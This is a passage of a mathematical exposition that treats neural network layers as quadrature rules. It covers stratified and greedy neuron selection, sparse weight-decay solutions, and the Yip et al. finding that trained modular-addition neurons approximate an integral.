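For the thresholds 0.10, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 from the first example, the factors change from 1/4 each to 0.45, −0.075, 0 and 0.625. The output at x = 1 falls from 0.588 to 0.478, much closer to the parabola's value of 0.5. With only four neurons, the fit does not improve everywhere, and at x = 0.25 it gets slightly worse.

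For large N, the rule reduces the L² error to order N^(−1/2 − β/(d+1)), where β, at most 1, measures how smoothly the output weight varies with the hidden parameters in the integral representation. Ballarin and colleagues prove the same order for the largest error under stratified sampling, apart from a factor that grows like √(log N). If the output weight is bounded but may jump arbitrarily between neighbouring neurons, they expect no gain over N^(−1/2) from small cells alone, because such cells no longer contain similar neurons.

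Under this rule, each output weight depends on the positions of the other neurons. So although the hidden parameters are independent, the neurons taken together with their output weights are not an independent sample, and redrawing them with replacement would restore the Monte Carlo error. A histogram of the hidden parameters therefore cannot show whether a network does better than random sampling.

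### Choosing neurons one at a time

Stratified sampling requires a parameter measure and a division into cells. Greedy selection needs only a set of candidate neurons, and at each step adds the one that best corrects the current error. It can be used to prune a large trained network, with the network's own neurons as the candidates and its output as the target f.

Suppose we have chosen n neurons with contributions φ_1, …, φ_n, and let S_n be the sum of φ_j − f over them. The error of their average is ‖S_n‖/n. Next, add the candidate φ for which the inner product of S_n and φ − f is smallest. The candidates average to f, so this inner product cannot be positive. If no candidate is further than B from f, it follows that

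‖S_{n+1}‖² ≤ ‖S_n‖² + B².

After N steps the squared error is at most B²/N, the same order as for random draws.

With finitely many candidates, greedy selection eventually does better. Their average f lies strictly inside their convex hull, so some ball of radius r around f also fits inside, within the space the candidates span. The smallest inner product is then at most −r‖S_n‖, and

‖S_{n+1}‖² ≤ ‖S_n‖² − 2r‖S_n‖ + B².

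The norm ‖S_n‖ cannot grow once it exceeds B²/(2r), so it always stays below B + B²/(2r). The squared error of the pruned network therefore falls like 1/N², compared with 1/N for a random selection. But r can be tiny in a wide network, and the bound improves on the random one only when N exceeds roughly (B/2r)². The bound also covers only the inputs where we measure the error. If we prune the hinge network to match the value 1/2 at x = 1, greedy selection can alternate between thresholds 0 and 1. This produces the line x/2, which is exact at x = 1 but twice as high as the parabola at x = 0.5.

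Sonoda develops a related method for infinitely many candidates, based on kernel quadrature. It uses a kernel on the hidden parameters to map each signed measure to a smooth function, and defines the distance between two measures as the distance between their functions. With a suitable kernel, two networks whose measures are close are guaranteed to have similar outputs. The method reduces the distance to the target measure step by step using conditional gradient, a greedy algorithm that in general again guarantees a squared error of order 1/N.

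Sonoda also gives an exponential rate, e^(−N), for targets strictly inside the region over which the algorithm searches. Without this condition, the rate can fail. The error for the parabola is at least of order 1/N² however we choose the hinges, so no method that adds one hinge per step can approximate it exponentially fast. Sonoda also notes that earlier greedy algorithms for neural networks were intractable because finding the best neuron to add at each step is itself a nonconvex problem.

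Greedy selection can produce an evenly spaced grid of thresholds when every step is easy to solve. In this example, the network starts as the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2). Each step adds a hinge where the network is furthest from the parabola, then refits the output weights so that the network meets the parabola at 0, at 1 and at every threshold. The gap on each piece is largest in the middle, so the first new threshold is 1/2, the next two are 1/4 and 3/4, and so on. After 127 additions, the thresholds are 1/128 apart and the largest error is 0.0000076.

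### Many copies of a few neurons

Regularized training can concentrate many neurons at a few points instead of spreading them out as a grid does. Weight decay favours fits with the smallest total absolute output weight, and Bach showed that with n training examples, at least one of these fits needs at most n distinct neurons.

This holds because we can remove neurons one at a time until at most n remain. Each neuron's responses to the n training examples form a list of n numbers. With more than n neurons, these lists are linearly dependent, so we can change the output weights in some direction without changing any output on the training data. For small changes, no output weight changes sign, so the total absolute weight varies linearly. Since it is already at its minimum, it cannot decrease in either direction and must stay constant. We can therefore keep changing the weights until one reaches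 zero, then remove that neuron.

A network of hinges whose thresholds can move within [0,1] can fit the single value 1/2 at x = 1 with one hinge. A hinge with threshold t has response 1 − t there, so it needs an output weight of (1/2)/(1 − t). This weight is smallest at t = 0, where it is 1/2. In a network of 100 neurons at this minimum, every neuron with a nonzero output weight has threshold 0, and the network computes x/2. With fixed thresholds and a small penalty on squared output weights, the solution was instead spread over the whole interval, with output weights proportional to 1 − t.

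If all 100 copies have output weight 1/2, redrawing them changes nothing, so the redrawn network has no sampling error. The neurons are formally independent draws from a distribution concentrated at a single point. With several distinct neurons, each repeated many times, redrawing changes the number of copies of each, and the error returns.

The counting argument shows only that a sparse solution exists. Other solutions with the same total weight may be spread out, as for the tilted parabola x²/2 − x/2, and training is not guaranteed to find the sparse one. The argument also stops being useful when n is larger than the number of neurons.

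### A trained layer that computes an integral

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found trained neurons that act as quadrature nodes. They studied small transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59. Attention is fixed in these models, so nearly all the nonlinear computation happens in one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The network scores every possible answer c and picks the one with the highest score.

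In the model they examined most closely, the neurons fell into four groups, each with its own frequency k, a whole multiple of 2π/59. Neuron i responds to a wave in a + b with some phase φ_i, and its effect on the score of c is a wave with phase almost exactly 2φ_i. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, the scores from one group are therefore a weighted sum over phases. That sum approximates the integral

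∫ max(0, cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c equals a + b modulo 59. In this reading, each neuron contributes a rectangle under the curve, with the integrand at φ_i as its height and a width set by the neuron's weights.

Yip and colleagues checked this interpretation by evaluating the sum for all inputs, which gave average errors of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. They also derived an upper bound on the error from the weights alone. This bound ranged from 48% to 70% across the four frequencies. Any value below 100% shows that the integral explains part of what the layer does, but the bound is more than ten times the actual error because it adds up the errors of all the rectangles. In the actual sum, a region with too much total width partly offsets a neighbouring one with too little.

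The phases are unevenly spaced. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases had a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. This is almost as uneven as independent uniform phases, for which the two values would be nearly equal. A mean gap of 0.054 corresponds to about 116 neurons. With equal weights, 116 independent phases would give an error of about 26%, and 116 evenly spaced phases would give an error below 0.1%. The trained group had an error of 5%.

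A Fourier expansion suggests how uneven phases can give such a small error. The integrand consists mostly of a constant and waves in 2φ and 4φ. Any weights with the right total integrate the constant correctly. The error stays small if the weighted sums of the two waves over the neurons nearly vanish, which imposes only four conditions. More than a hundred neurons can meet these conditions through small coordinated changes to phases or weights that leave the gaps looking random. Similarly, in the hinge network trained on one value, tiny shifts in the output weights removed the sampling error at x = 1. Yip and colleagues did not test whether the phases or the weights are responsible.

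Yip and colleagues trained 151 models. In 100 of them, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. These 100 models had 358 groups of neurons, and in 82% of the groups all the measured errors were below 10%. In 54 of the 100 models, the mean gap between phases exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps, which they took as a sign of roughly uniform phases. At a single frequency, independent phases would pass this test about half of the time, so it hardly distinguishes even spacing from random placement.

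The integral also does not fully explain the scores. The factor that depends on a − b sometimes comes close to zero, which would make the scores of different answers nearly equal. A weaker second wave in each neuron, at twice the main frequency, compensates for this.

### From toy cases to large networks

The hinges and the modular-addition neurons each have only one free parameter that matters, a threshold or a phase, which is the most favourable case for quadrature. For a ReLU layer with 4,000 inputs, however, the worst-case error can fall no faster than about n^(-0.5004), where n is the number of neurons. Ignoring constants, perfect placement of a million neurons would reduce the error by only about half a percent compared with independent draws from a suitable distribution.

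But the number of inputs can overstate the difficulty. The modular-addition layer receives vectors of 128 numbers, but training arranged its neurons into a few families with one phase each. If a large network also has families whose neurons differ in only one or two parameters, placing neurons well within a family could matter as much as it does for the hinges. The worst-case rates do not rule this out, because they apply to the hardest functions, and a network's actual task may be much easier.

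Finding such families is the harder problem. Yip and colleagues knew from earlier work which waves to look for, and could check their integral on every input because there are only 59² pairs. With a language model, we don't know in advance what to look for and can't check every input. We could still redraw the neurons within a suspected family and compare the errors, as in the earlier test for coordination. This doesn't require a formula for the integral, but it does require the function that the family approximates, which is usually unknown.
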